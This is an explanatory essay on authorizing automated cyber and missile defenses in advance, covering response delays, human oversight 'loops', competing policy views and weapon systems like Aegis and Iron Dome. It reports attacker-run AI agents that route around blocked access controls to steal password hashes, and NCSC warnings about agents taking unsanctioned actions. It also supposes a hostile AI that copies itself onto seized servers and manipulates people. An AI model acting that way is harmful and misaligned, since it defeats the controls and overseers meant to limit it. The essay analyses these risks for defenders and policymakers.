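# Authorizing Automatic Defense in Advance: How Far It Closes the Speed Gap and What Oversight It Gives Up

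## What authorizing a response in advance means

Pre-delegation means that people authorize a defensive response before an attack, and the response then runs without further approval when the attack comes. Stock exchanges do something similar when they set rules that automatically halt trading after a sharp fall in prices. Armed forces pre-delegate when they set a missile-defense system to fire at incoming missiles by itself, and companies do when they let security software disconnect an infected computer from the network at night, while nobody is awake to approve it. In each case people still make the decision, but they make it in advance, about a whole class of events, without seeing the particular event that will trigger the response.

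Defenders authorize responses in advance so that they can act faster. A defender who must first reach a manager, a commander or a lawyer can lose to an attacker who needs no permission. But no one with authority reviews the case before the response begins, so a mistake in the rule or the sensor data directly affects the response.

Advance authorization matters for AI risk because a rogue AI system would not be constrained by law or human supervision, while the lawful AI systems defending against it might have to wait for human approval. Authorizing those defenders in advance also carries risk. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that AI agents can take unintended or unsanctioned actions, and that the risk grows with their autonomy.

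### The four parts of the delay

A defender spends time on four steps between the start of an attack and the moment a response takes effect. Detection is noticing a sign of the attack. Diagnosis is working out what the sign means, such as whether a strange login comes from an intruder or a traveling employee. Authorization is getting permission to respond from someone entitled to give it, and execution is carrying out the response.

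D, G, A and E are these four times, in that order, and T is the time the attacker needs to reach some goal. The defender finishes first if D + G + A + E is less than T. Pre-delegation reduces A to roughly zero and leaves D, G and E unchanged.

Suppose a company's sensors take 5 minutes to flag an intruder, an analyst takes 10 to understand the alert, reaching a manager with the authority to disconnect a server takes 40, and disconnecting it takes 1. The whole response takes 56 minutes, which is too slow to stop an intruder who needs 29 minutes to move from the first machine to a second. If the manager had approved this kind of disconnection in advance, the company could skip the 40-minute step and disconnect the server after 16 minutes, 13 minutes before the intruder would reach the second machine.

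If the intruder needs only 27 seconds, a 16-minute response is far too slow. Suppose the company has software do the diagnosis as well, in practically no time. The response then takes 5 + 1 = 6 minutes, which is still more than thirteen times as long as the intruder needs. Even the one minute of execution is too long by itself.

So pre-delegation changes the result only for intruders who need between 16 and 56 minutes. This company stops slower intruders without early approval and can't stop faster ones even with it. Lowering the 16-minute limit takes better sensors, quicker diagnosis or faster machinery. Quicker diagnosis also brings a different kind of risk from early approval, because software that judges alerts alone will sometimes produce a false positive, a harmless event that the defense treats as an attack.

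Real organizations seldom publish how long each stage of their response to an attack took. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a nonprofit run by volunteers, did so, and Columbus (2026) reports its figures in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*. On September 21, 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to take full control of DIVD's ticketing system, and AI agents then ran the rest of the attack. Paganini (2026), in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*, reports that an agent also carried out the break-in. DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes. It took 19 hours to mount a first response, during which the team drew up a containment plan, and another nine hours to contain the attack.

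Detection took about one percent of that total. It is unclear how much of the 19 hours was spent waiting for permission, since that stretch also included planning and the volunteers had to assemble in person. A pre-approved plan would presumably have saved many of those hours. It would have saved less of the last nine hours, unless software had carried out the steps.

### How fast attackers move

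The usual figure for T in computer security is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access to a network and the move to a second machine. Until that move, a defender may be able to stop the intrusion by isolating one computer. The US security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018, when it put the average at 1 hour and 58 minutes. The invented company's 56-minute response, even with a hard-to-reach manager, would have beaten that average by about an hour.

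For 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average breakout time of 29 minutes among criminal intrusions and a fastest case of 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access. A defender who needs 16 minutes will lose to the fastest intrusions, but an average and a single record give little indication of how common those are. CrowdStrike used to hold itself to a "1-10-60" rule, which meant detecting an intrusion in one minute, investigating it in ten and remediating it in sixty. Adam Meyers, who leads the company's work tracking attackers, told Columbus that the rule is "kind of dead".

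Reports from autumn 2026 describe a newer kind of intrusion, in which AI agents choose and issue the commands. In October CrowdStrike profiled four attackers it had traced between May and August, all of whom used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. One attacker compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organizations, using a "Supervisor" agent to pick each task and an "Executor" agent to carry it out. When access controls blocked the agent's first attempt inside one network, it switched to another route within 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack) from the server that controls logins for the whole network. By Meyers's count, agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person at a keyboard.

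This does not take great skill either. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that two of the four groups broke into numerous organizations even though they had only simple software linking the language model to outside tools. CrowdStrike could watch the agents because all four groups had left their systems in openly readable directories. The sample therefore includes only careless attackers, and more careful ones may behave differently.

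Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same speedup. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which attackers handed intrusions to AI agents that used standard tools. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reports that there were more than ten between July and September, and that the median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds with a human typing to 1.4 seconds once an agent took over. One agent tried five ways of gaining higher privileges, moving to the next when one failed.

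An attack made up of fast commands can still last for hours. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) investigated a ransom case in which agents did in under ten hours what would normally take human teams about two weeks. Ten hours is ample time for the invented company, which needs 56 minutes to respond, provided it notices the attack early. But Amazon's security chief described an agent that completed a full attack on a decoy system in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. Even with approval signed in advance, the company would need 16 minutes, which is too slow to stop an attack like that.

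This spread is part of why the breakout measure is now in dispute. At CrowdStrike's conference in September 2026, its chief executive, George Kurtz, announced that "breakout time is over", and its president, Michael Sentonas, said there was "no gap left to measure". The company's own figures for 2025 don't support the second claim, since the gap averaged 29 minutes and was still measurable, at 27 seconds, in the fastest case. A better objection to the measure is that it covers a single step. An agent that issues hundreds of commands before moving to a second machine may already have done the damage, and breakout time would not reflect it.

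Other end points give very different values of T. Unit 42's fastest cases took 72 minutes from first access to the theft of data, compared with four minutes in CrowdStrike's quickest case. The security firm Mandiant measures how long the first intruder takes to pass access on to a second group, and the median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Columbus also describes measures that time each stage of the defender's response separately, as DIVD did. CrowdStrike's executives have not agreed on a replacement.

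Nearly all of these numbers come from companies that sell security products or services, and several come from a sales conference. The vendors have reason to stress the fastest cases, and outsiders cannot easily check them. The direction of change has better support. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC, a government body, has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC found that the agents work faster than unaided humans and search more exhaustively, but exploit no new weaknesses. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, at least until someone builds stealthier ones. The noise helps the defender by shortening D, which early approval cannot shorten.

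### What an authorization contains

Suppose the invented company's manager puts the approval in writing. If an office laptop starts encrypting more than 200 files a minute, software must disconnect it from the network. The software may disconnect only office laptops, never servers, and no more than 20 machines in an hour. The permission lapses after 90 days unless the manager renews it. The analyst on duty can stop or reverse a disconnection.

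The trigger is the observed condition that sets off the response, here the rate of encryption. It is always a proxy for what the manager cares about. Software can measure how many files are encrypted per minute but not whether the intent is malicious, so an employee making an encrypted backup might trigger the disconnection. The disconnection is the authorized action, and it is a form of containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading without striking the attacker.

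Scope limits where, against what and how often the action may run. In this case, it caps the harm from a bad trigger at 20 laptops an hour. Expiry is when the permission ends. It matters because the manager approved a response for the network as it was that day, and networks change. The override is a named person's power to stop or undo the action.

Authorizations differ a good deal in how much people decide beforehand. The table gives five common forms.

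| Form | What people decide before the attack | What remains open until the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | One trigger and one action | Only whether the trigger occurs |
| Playbook | A written sequence of steps, with any branches | Which branch applies |
| Automatic mode | The settings, and when to switch the mode on | Which targets the system engages, and when |
| Standing authorization | Who may act, and within what limits | Whether and how the holder acts |
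| Adaptive AI agent | A goal, a set of permissions and some prohibitions | The steps themselves |

A circuit breaker is a fixed rule that halts trading when prices move by a set amount. A playbook for a stolen password might have software lock the account, end its open sessions and then isolate the computer if the account has accessed certain files. In an automatic mode, such as those on some missile-defense systems, the operators choose when to turn the mode on and which settings to use, and the machine picks the individual targets.

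Standing authorization differs from the other four forms because it is a grant of authority and need not involve a machine. A duty officer who may shut down a network link without calling headquarters has standing authorization. The officer still has to think and may hesitate, but does not have to wait for a superior. The other four forms all depend on some authority of this kind, since somebody must have had the right to switch the software on.

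The person who signs off on a fixed rule or a playbook can read everything the software might do, but nobody can do that for an adaptive AI agent, because it chooses its own steps toward a goal. The NCSC envisages a future in which AI agents find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention, Computer Weekly reports, although Martin notes that the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, does not yet consider autonomous defenses mature enough to rely on. Attackers already use agents this way. In the Unit 42 campaigns, a human supplied the first access and set the objective, such as the payment system, and the agent worked out the rest. Defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can, according to the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*.

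### Where the human stands

People who write about automated defense describe human control by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" that runs from observation to action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens, as at the company with the 40-minute wait. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising human stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no human can intervene in time.

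Under pre-delegation, no human approves each action as it happens. Whether a supervisor is still on the loop depends on the veto window, the time in which they can stop an automatic action before it takes effect. If a laptop goes offline one second after the trigger and the analyst needs twenty seconds to read the alert, the analyst is out of the loop, even with a stop button on the screen. The analyst can still reverse that action later by reconnecting the laptop, but some actions are irreversible, such as an interceptor missile hitting an airliner.

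A longer veto window gives a person time to object but restores some of the delay. If the invented company holds every disconnection for 10 minutes, its response time rises from 16 minutes to 26, which is still faster than a 29-minute breakout. A 15-minute hold raises it to 31 minutes, and the company is again too slow. Any hold long enough to be useful would be too slow against the intruder who breaks out in 27 seconds.

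## Three views on how much to authorize in advance

Few people who write about automated defense want a human to approve every action or software to act without limits. They disagree about how much authority to give software in advance. Advocates of wide delegation would let software choose and carry out most responses within limits that people set beforehand. Advocates of narrow delegation would automate only small, reversible actions and leave the rest to a human. Skeptics doubt that delegating authority lets defenders catch up with attackers, or think its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

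### Wide delegation

Jan Kallberg, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, called for pre-delegation in computer security in a 2020 opinion piece for the defense news site C4ISRNET. He wrote in a personal capacity. His model was the early Cold War, when intercontinental missiles cut planners' time to react from days to minutes, so they authorized responses beforehand. Kallberg expected attacks at computer speed to put network defenders in the same position.

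Kallberg also conceded that a network might need hundreds of scenarios, so defenders would have to choose, perhaps starting with attacks that had already hit others. He also acknowledged that people would write those scenarios from what they believed about their own systems, and would leave out the parts they wrongly thought secure. Attackers who can probe a network all year round could learn what sets off the response and avoid it. He recommended pre-delegation anyway, because doing nothing about faster attacks would give attackers the initiative. He wanted humans to keep the larger operational decisions and AI to carry out the tactical moves.

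*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a policy paper from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, goes further than Kallberg. His defenders would work from scenarios they had thought through, whereas this paper is about software that selects among several permitted responses by itself. Its starting point is the "governance latency gap", which arises when a system can operate safely only by acting faster than people can judge, authorize or account for the action. A power grid, for example, might have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. Since no human can decide that fast, the paper argues that people should decide earlier, when they design and configure the system. The people who built and deployed it would then be accountable for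 what it does.

People would set the limits in a document called an autonomy envelope. It lists the actions that software may take alone, such as isolating part of a network or slowing traffic. It also lists what software may alter only under emergency authority, such as the logic in protection relays, the devices that cut off faulty sections of a grid. Each permission has a time limit, and the system needs a safe state to fall back on if its sensors fail. This resembles the invented company's written approval for disconnecting laptops, except that the software can choose among several actions.

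A second device, the escalation threshold, returns some decisions to a human. In slightly simplified notation, the software must escalate if

t > t_max, or c < c_min, or r > r_max, or x > x_max,

where t is time, c is the software's confidence in its own assessment, r is the estimated risk and x is the effect on outsiders. One breach is enough. The software must then ask for permission or drop into a mode with less authority.

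Suppose a utility sets c_min at 90 percent and its software concludes with 95 percent confidence that an intruder controls a substation's computer. If isolating the substation would affect only that utility, the software acts at once. If it would also disrupt a neighboring utility, x is too high and the software must wait for human approval, even though its confidence is the same and the attacker is just as fast. The delay therefore remains in the cases with the widest consequences.

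Much therefore depends on the thresholds, and Yazdinejad and colleagues give no values for them. They also list deception (using decoys to mislead an intruder) both as an action software may take alone and as one that should trigger escalation. Their evidence is a stylized scenario rather than a trial, and they describe fully agentic defense as largely conceptual or at an early stage. They have a professional interest in the field, since Yazdinejad researches autonomous cybersecurity and Karimipour directs a laboratory for smart cyber-physical systems, but they are not selling a product.

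Some advocates want AI to respond to attacks without a human approving each action. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026), chief executive of Sevii, urges defenders to take AI "off the leash". The article promotes a category of product called autonomous defense and remediation. He argues that teams spend months writing playbooks that are probably obsolete by the time they work, so AI agents should investigate each alert and reason about how to fix the problem. The security company Holocron makes a similar case in BizTechReports' *Machine-Speed Cyber Warfare Forces Shift Beyond Human-in-the-Loop Security Models* (2026), arguing that better workflows cannot close the speed gap while a human must still approve each action. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and was starting an AI security company, told Axios that within five years AI agents would attack and defend with few humans involved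 on either side.

Aubley's figures support him less than he suggests. He puts attackers' average head start at 241 days, but waiting for a manager's approval probably accounts for little of that, since presumably nobody has noticed the intruder for most of it. He also promises repairs "in minutes", which would be faster than the average breakout time of 29 minutes but slower than the record of 27 seconds. His proposal also keeps some human oversight. The software would repair low-risk machines on its own, but the security team would have to approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems.

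### Narrow delegation

Dave Chismon, the official who wrote the NCSC's post *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), thinks human approval exists for good reasons. He begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. An attacker asks whether an exploit works or how to avoid detection. A defender has to find the budget for a new server, agree on a time for patching, or get approval for a firewall change when nobody is certain what it might break (examples from the post, cited in Heaton, *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, 2026).

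In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) sets out two consequences that Chismon draws for automation. First, attacking software gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit works or the malware contacts its owner, but defensive work often has no such signal. Software can check that it has disconnected a laptop, but it cannot easily check that disconnecting the laptop was right. Second, a failed attack may do the attacker no harm, while a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can take down the VPN that staff use to connect from home. Chismon concludes that people must judge each step and take responsibility for it. He adds that some directors would see a botched defense that shut down the company's systems as much like an attack that did so, except that they could not confront the attacker.

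On this view, some of the 40 minutes that the invented company takes to approve a disconnection may be useful, because the manager may use them to find out what else the disconnection would break. If the manager is asleep or in a meeting, the whole delay is wasted. The argument doesn't establish which kind of delay is more common.

Chismon does not reject automation either. He advises organizations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize threat intelligence for analysts, and the NCSC post offers five measures for judging anything more ambitious: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The invented company's laptop rule does well on all five. It can disconnect at most 20 machines an hour, an employee loses only some work, critical servers are not affected, the action is always the same, and an analyst can undo it by reconnecting the laptop. Automatically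 disconnecting the server that controls every employee's login would do badly on reach, impact and criticality, even though an analyst could reconnect that too.

Government guidance elsewhere is similar. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes agentic AI as able to automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the NCSC advised organizations in August 2026 to keep human oversight for higher-risk uses, backed by technical controls and with named people responsible for what the agents do. The agencies have a reason to be cautious, since they would share the blame for a failure that followed their advice. The NCSC also has a reason to favor agentic AI, because it is building an agentic defense called Cyber Shield.

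The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece from May 2026, accepts most of the argument about speed and reaches a related position. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack. That average fell to a year around 2021 and a month in 2025, then below a week and below a day in 2026. In May it was projected to reach an hour by the end of the year and a minute by 2028. The clock measures how long defenders have to patch a flaw, not how fast an intruder moves once inside, so it is better evidence for approving patches in advance than for letting software disconnect machines.

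The author then questions what human review adds. A reviewer who redoes the AI's work loses most of the time the AI saved. One who doesn't can catch obvious errors but can't verify the reasoning, and under pressure ends up approving whatever the AI proposes. The review then still delays the defense but doesn't provide the safety it was meant to. The author recommends slowing the system or narrowing its scope until people can review its decisions properly, or else admitting that the decisions are automatic and designing the controls for that.

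Which course to take should depend on the action. The author distinguishes actions by whether they can be reversed, whether their effects are contained, and how broad their consequences are, and objects to any rule that treats them all alike. The extremes are automatically patching an isolated system and automatically selecting targets for lethal strikes. Chismon's patch that takes down the VPN lies between them, because an engineer can remove it, but the whole staff may have lost a day's work by then.

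The weakness of narrow delegation is that the systems it reserves for human judgment are often the ones attackers most want. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike profiled, an AI agent switched to a new route and, 17 minutes later, took password hashes from the server that controlled logins. The invented company would still have been trying to reach its manager. Aubley's scheme would have the same weakness, since it also requires approval for high-value systems. In computer security, at least, the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, and they disagree mostly about systems of moderate importance.

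### The case that delegation will not close the gap

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues that fast attacks are not new. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, written as MalwareTech (2026), he cites SQL Slammer, a self-copying program from 2003 whose infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. It reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. At that rate, one infected machine becomes about 130 in the minute the invented company needs to carry out a disconnection, so approving it early would make no difference. Hutchins wants defenders to focus on preventing attacks, with measures that are not particularly novel and do not need AI.

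Part of his case is already out of date. At the beginning of September 2026 he wrote that most attackers had not yet adopted generative AI, but the NCSC has since reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. Slammer also followed a fixed program, and an agent that tries another route when one fails is harder to shut out by closing a single flaw. His point about speed still stands, and it applies to defenders too. Language models are slow compared with ordinary code, so a defensive agent that reasons about each alert will respond more slowly than a fixed rule. But prevention also takes time, because somebody has to approve the patch or the firewall change.

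*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) explains in more detail why delay persists. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected arguments about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict and asked how better AI would affect each argument. He calls his answers preliminary. He writes that single steps such as a network scan are already fast, and that AI will hardly speed them up. Whole operations, he argues, are slow because people and institutions have to decide what they want, and their pace depends mostly on "brazenness and willingness to delegate".

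That could be read as an argument for wide delegation, and Lohn agrees that organizations can delegate tactical decisions such as whether to wipe a compromised computer. But he replies that removing any approval brings technical, social or legal risks, some of which the organization may not accept, so bureaucratic delay may persist even with very advanced AI. Even full delegation to superhuman machines might not end the delay, because the people with a stake in a decision often want different things and haven't said so, and somebody has to find out what they want. In a hospital, for example, doctors, engineers and lawyers might disagree about whether to disconnect scanners that an intruder has reached but not yet damaged.

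Yazdinejad and colleagues could answer that the design stage is the right time to ask them, since no attacker is waiting. This seems right for the scanners, which anyone could anticipate. Asking then helps less with a conflict nobody foresaw, because people rarely have settled preferences about choices they have never considered.

The need for reliability also limits speed. Lohn notes that if users will tolerate only one restart a day, defenders cannot install updates as fast as attacks come, even with approval in advance. As an example of what can go wrong, he cites the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers and grounded airlines in 2024. He also expects fear to drive delegation. Organizations may hand decisions to AI because they think their rivals will, and this may speed the change more than any improvement in AI. The Cipher Brief piece is an example of this reasoning, since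 its argument rests partly on what adversaries "may" be willing to do.

A legal objection would hold even if approval took no time. Suppose a hostile AI system that answers to nobody faces an equally capable defensive one that does what its owners want. The owners are people, companies or governments that have to obey the law and are liable if they don't, so a defensive system that serves them faithfully must obey it too. The hostile system has more options because it can break into servers and run copies of itself there, hire people with stolen money, and manipulate others into helping. Pre-delegation changes when a defender may act but doesn't expand what the law allows. The invented company's manager can waive the 40-minute wait but cannot authorize a break-in at the server the attack comes from.

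Who runs a defensive AI determines what it may do. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but has few legal options beyond them. A police force has wider powers, but usually only after someone has broken a law, and only on its own territory. The police might never be able to act against a hostile system that operated from abroad or gained influence by lawful persuasion. An army can act abroad, but the country it acts in may treat this as an act of war.

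Governments could loosen the rules for defensive AI. Lohn thinks companies might gain more freedom to disrupt attacks near their source if defense within their own networks became much harder. But software with permission to enter other people's computers could harm bystanders or provoke another state. It would also be more dangerous if it turned out to be misaligned, meaning that its aims differed from its owners'. Legislators might well refuse to grant such powers until after a disaster.

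How much the handicap matters depends on whether a single success can decide the contest. If an attack must pass four independent barriers that each stop half of all attempts, one attempt in sixteen gets through, but half get through if the attacker finds a route that crosses only one barrier. A hostile AI that could win outright in one area, for example with a biological weapon, would have such a route.

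Lawful defenders also have advantages. They can raise money openly, work with the authorities and draw on public trust. The *International AI Safety Report* from the security firm NCC Group adds that defenders can more easily use the most capable AI models, because attackers must avoid exposing themselves. That advantage has limits, since all four attackers in CrowdStrike's October report used a leading American company's coding agent.

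### Questions that divide the three views

The clearest disagreement is over speed. Hutchins and Lohn would have to concede some of their argument if defenders could identify attacks they stopped only because they skipped approval. Armed forces, stock exchanges and security teams have all used automatic responses long enough to leave a record.

Unforeseen attacks are a problem for every version of wide delegation. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, warns that a military targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident but wrong answers in another, and that operators cannot reliably notice in time. This seriously weakens the escalation threshold, which sends a case to a human when the software's confidence, c, falls below c_min. If the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence, c stays above c_min and the case never reaches a human. ARI also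 expects adversaries to exploit autonomous systems by poisoning their data or feeding them misleading inputs. Kallberg worried about attackers who learn to avoid triggering the defense. An attacker might also trigger it deliberately, so that it shuts down machines its owner needs.

Narrow delegation depends on having enough reversible actions that also stop attacks, and just as much on human vetoes being worthwhile. *War Room (2026)*, an outlet of the US Army War College, published an argument that machine-speed systems will probably cancel whatever modest advantages humans have as decision-makers, and that people under pressure will start bundling decisions to clear the backlog. If so, reserving the important cases for humans protects much less than Chismon hopes. Wide delegation would also be less safe, because the hardest cases pass its escalation thresholds and go to the same people.

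All three camps face the question of legal authority, since even a modest standing authorization needs someone with the right to grant it. Legal authority also affects who is responsible for a mistake. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe accountability as spread across designers, deployers, vendors and operators, which could leave an injured party with no particular party to hold responsible. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, warned in the same Axios report against removing humans entirely from the review of agents' actions, because defenders will need to know who was responsible for a decision and why they made it.

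Trust in AI agents matters most to people like Aubley, who want software to work out its own steps. In Chismon's view, making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem. The Cipher Brief article is more open to giving up human review, but calls for adversarial testing and trials under realistic conditions first. It says defenders lack evidence from such tests for most of the autonomous systems they are fielding or considering.

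## Automatic defense against rockets, missiles and drones

Air-defense crews used automatic systems decades before stock exchanges or computer-security teams did. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces this early automation to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and, after the war, to the fear of atomic attack on the United States. From the late 1950s SAGE, the network that directed US continental air defense, combined reports from many radars into tracks and showed operators which defenses could reach each target, and the operators then gave the order to attack. Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that the US Navy tested in 1977, can fire without such an order. It handles every step from search and threat evaluation to firing and ceasing fire, according to GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, a Pentagon reference page.

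### One engagement, step by step

A warship's radar may not detect a missile skimming the waves until it is about 20 kilometers away, because the curve of the earth can hide such a low object. Software then joins successive radar returns into a path with a speed and a heading, and classifies the object by comparing that path with how missiles and aircraft move. The ship also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer.

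If no answer comes and the object is fast and low, the software predicts where it will land and assigns a weapon that can reach it in time. The weapon fires, and the radar checks whether the target is still there. If it is, the ship fires again. When several targets arrive together, the software must also choose among them. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, says that Israel's command system uses physical measurements to select the interceptor and gives priority to the threats that could do the most harm to cities or strategic sites.

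With a human in the loop, the request for permission comes just before firing. The time available is the missile's distance divided by its speed. A missile first seen at 20 km leaves about 67 seconds if it flies at 300 meters per second, a little under the speed of sound, and 22 seconds at 900. The ship can't spend all of that time getting permission, because its interceptor needs time to fly out.

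Suppose the ship needs 8 seconds after first detecting a missile to be ready to fire. Its interceptors average 900 m/s, the same speed as the faster missile. They cannot hit anything closer than 2 km, and each has a 70 percent chance of success. Judging whether a shot worked takes 2 seconds. If the ship fires t seconds after detection, the faster missile is then 20 − 0.9t km away, and the interceptor meets it halfway.

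With advance approval, the ship fires at 8 seconds and the interceptor meets the missile 6.4 km out. If it misses, a second one can still meet the missile at 2.3 km. Two shots, each with a 70 percent chance of hitting, give the ship a 91 percent chance of survival. If an officer takes 5 seconds to approve the first shot, it meets the missile at about 4 km and there is no time for another, so the chance of survival falls to 70 percent. If the officer takes 10 seconds, the first shot would have to hit the missile at 1.9 km, which is too close, and the ship has no chance of survival with these weapons.

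Firing two interceptors at once would make up for the 5-second delay but not the 10-second delay, and it would waste one interceptor whenever the first would have been enough. Against the 300 m/s missile, a 10-second approval still leaves time for several shots. If the radar picks up the 900 m/s missile only at 8 km, the ship is too late even with approval in advance.

Phalanx is meant for missiles that have already passed the other defenses, and its operators have far less time. If the gun's range is 1.5 km, a missile flying at 900 m/s crosses it in 1.7 seconds, which is too short for anyone to read a display and approve the shot. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* gives the gun's rate of fire as 4,500 rounds a minute, so it could fire about 125 rounds before the missile struck.

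The US frigate Stark had a Phalanx gun in May 1987, when an Iraqi jet attacked it in the Persian Gulf and 37 sailors died. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, its captain, Glenn Brindel, said that he had no warning of the missile until a lookout saw it, and that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic mode during the last few seconds. Brindel had an interest in stressing how little time there was, but if his account is right, the gun might still have stopped the missile had it already been in automatic mode. Authorizing automatic fire in advance doesn't help if the crew still has to switch the gun to that mode after the attack begins.

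### What people decide beforehand and what they can still stop

| System | What people decide beforehand | What they can do during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx (ship gun) | Whether the gun is in automatic mode | Order it to stop, though often with only seconds to do so |
| Aegis (warship missiles), most automatic mode | Which tracks qualify as targets, by features such as speed, position and identity | Halt an engagement |
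| Patriot (land-based missiles), most automatic mode | The mode, and which tracks qualify as targets | Halt an engagement |
| Iron Dome (short-range rocket defense) | The areas to protect | Supervise launches; public accounts differ on whether an operator approves each one |
| Trophy (armored vehicles) | Whether the system is on | Almost nothing once a rocket is in flight |

Aegis is the US Navy's main air-defense system, and its radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Crews control it with "doctrine statements", which a Navy training text from Integrated Publishing describes as automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. In an invented example, Aegis would fire at anything below 100 meters that is flying toward the ship faster than 250 m/s and gives no friendly reply. This rule has the same form as the one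 for disconnecting laptops.

An Aegis crew can automate some steps and do others by hand (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). In manual operation, sailors evaluate each track and label it friendly, unknown or hostile. Separate doctrines can automatically send the IFF query, assign the label, or clear false tracks such as weather from the screen. The Auto SM setting identifies threatening targets but leaves firing to a person. Under Auto-Special, Aegis automatically fires at targets that meet the set conditions, and a human can halt it.

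Patriot, which the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles, has nearly the same options, but the Army and Navy have used them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile. The Navy trained its crews to check targets' identities themselves even when the software was also doing so. The Army's approach drew criticism after Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft in 2003. How much a force delegates therefore depends on its orders and training as well as the system's capabilities.

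Some US ships have the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines several sensors and weapons. Integrated Publishing's *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* explains that the Ship Self-Defense System can recommend an engagement to its operators or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons, jam the missile's radar and release decoys. A crew might reasonably automate the jamming and decoys before the guns, because releasing a decoy by mistake rarely kills anyone.

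Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets, depends heavily on predicting where each rocket will land. An unguided rocket follows a predictable arc once its motor burns out, so software can calculate early whether it will hit a town or a field. The system can then save interceptors by not firing at rockets headed for fields.

Trophy protects tanks by using small radars and launchers to fire pellets at incoming rockets. A rocket fired from 100 meters away at 300 m/s arrives in a third of a second, about as long as a person takes to react to a flash of light. The crew can turn Trophy off when friendly infantry are close by, but nobody can veto a particular shot.

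Technology has also restored some human control. The later Block 1B version of Phalanx has control stations where operators can see a target before the gun engages it, according to *Last line of defense* from RTX, which makes Phalanx. This is useful against helicopters and speedboats, which Block 1B can also engage, but would be much less useful against a missile travelling at 900 m/s.

### Why these settings suit automation

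All five systems perform a narrow task. They respond to physical measurements, which are tied much more closely to the danger than the invented company's file-encryption rate. Few harmless objects fly toward a warship at several hundred meters per second. An attacker cannot disguise a rocket's speed, and the laws of motion determine where it lands.

The defended zone is usually small, and commanders can often keep their own forces out of it. A ship's captain, for example, can tell friendly pilots which route to take home. Short range also limits the harm from a wrong shot, though a ship's gun can still hit whatever lies behind the target. The consequence of not firing is easy to see, since the missile will hit the ship if the prediction is right.

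Aircraft fit this description less well, because friendly, civilian and hostile planes can share the same speeds and heights. Radar alone can't reliably tell them apart, and identification friend or foe (IFF) depends on working equipment. Humans don't necessarily do better. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, after misreading it as a descending military aircraft. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified it as a climbing civilian plane.

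Slow drones are hard to defend against because they can come in large numbers and it is difficult to tell whose they are. Their speed matters less, since a propeller drone flying at 50 m/s takes 400 seconds to cover 20 km, which gives a person nearly seven minutes to decide about a single drone.

### How many missiles the defenses stopped

Iran's attacks on Israel and the Gulf states between 2024 and 2026 were the largest recent tests of such defenses against ballistic missiles. The defending governments supplied most of the figures, and they did not all count the same thing.

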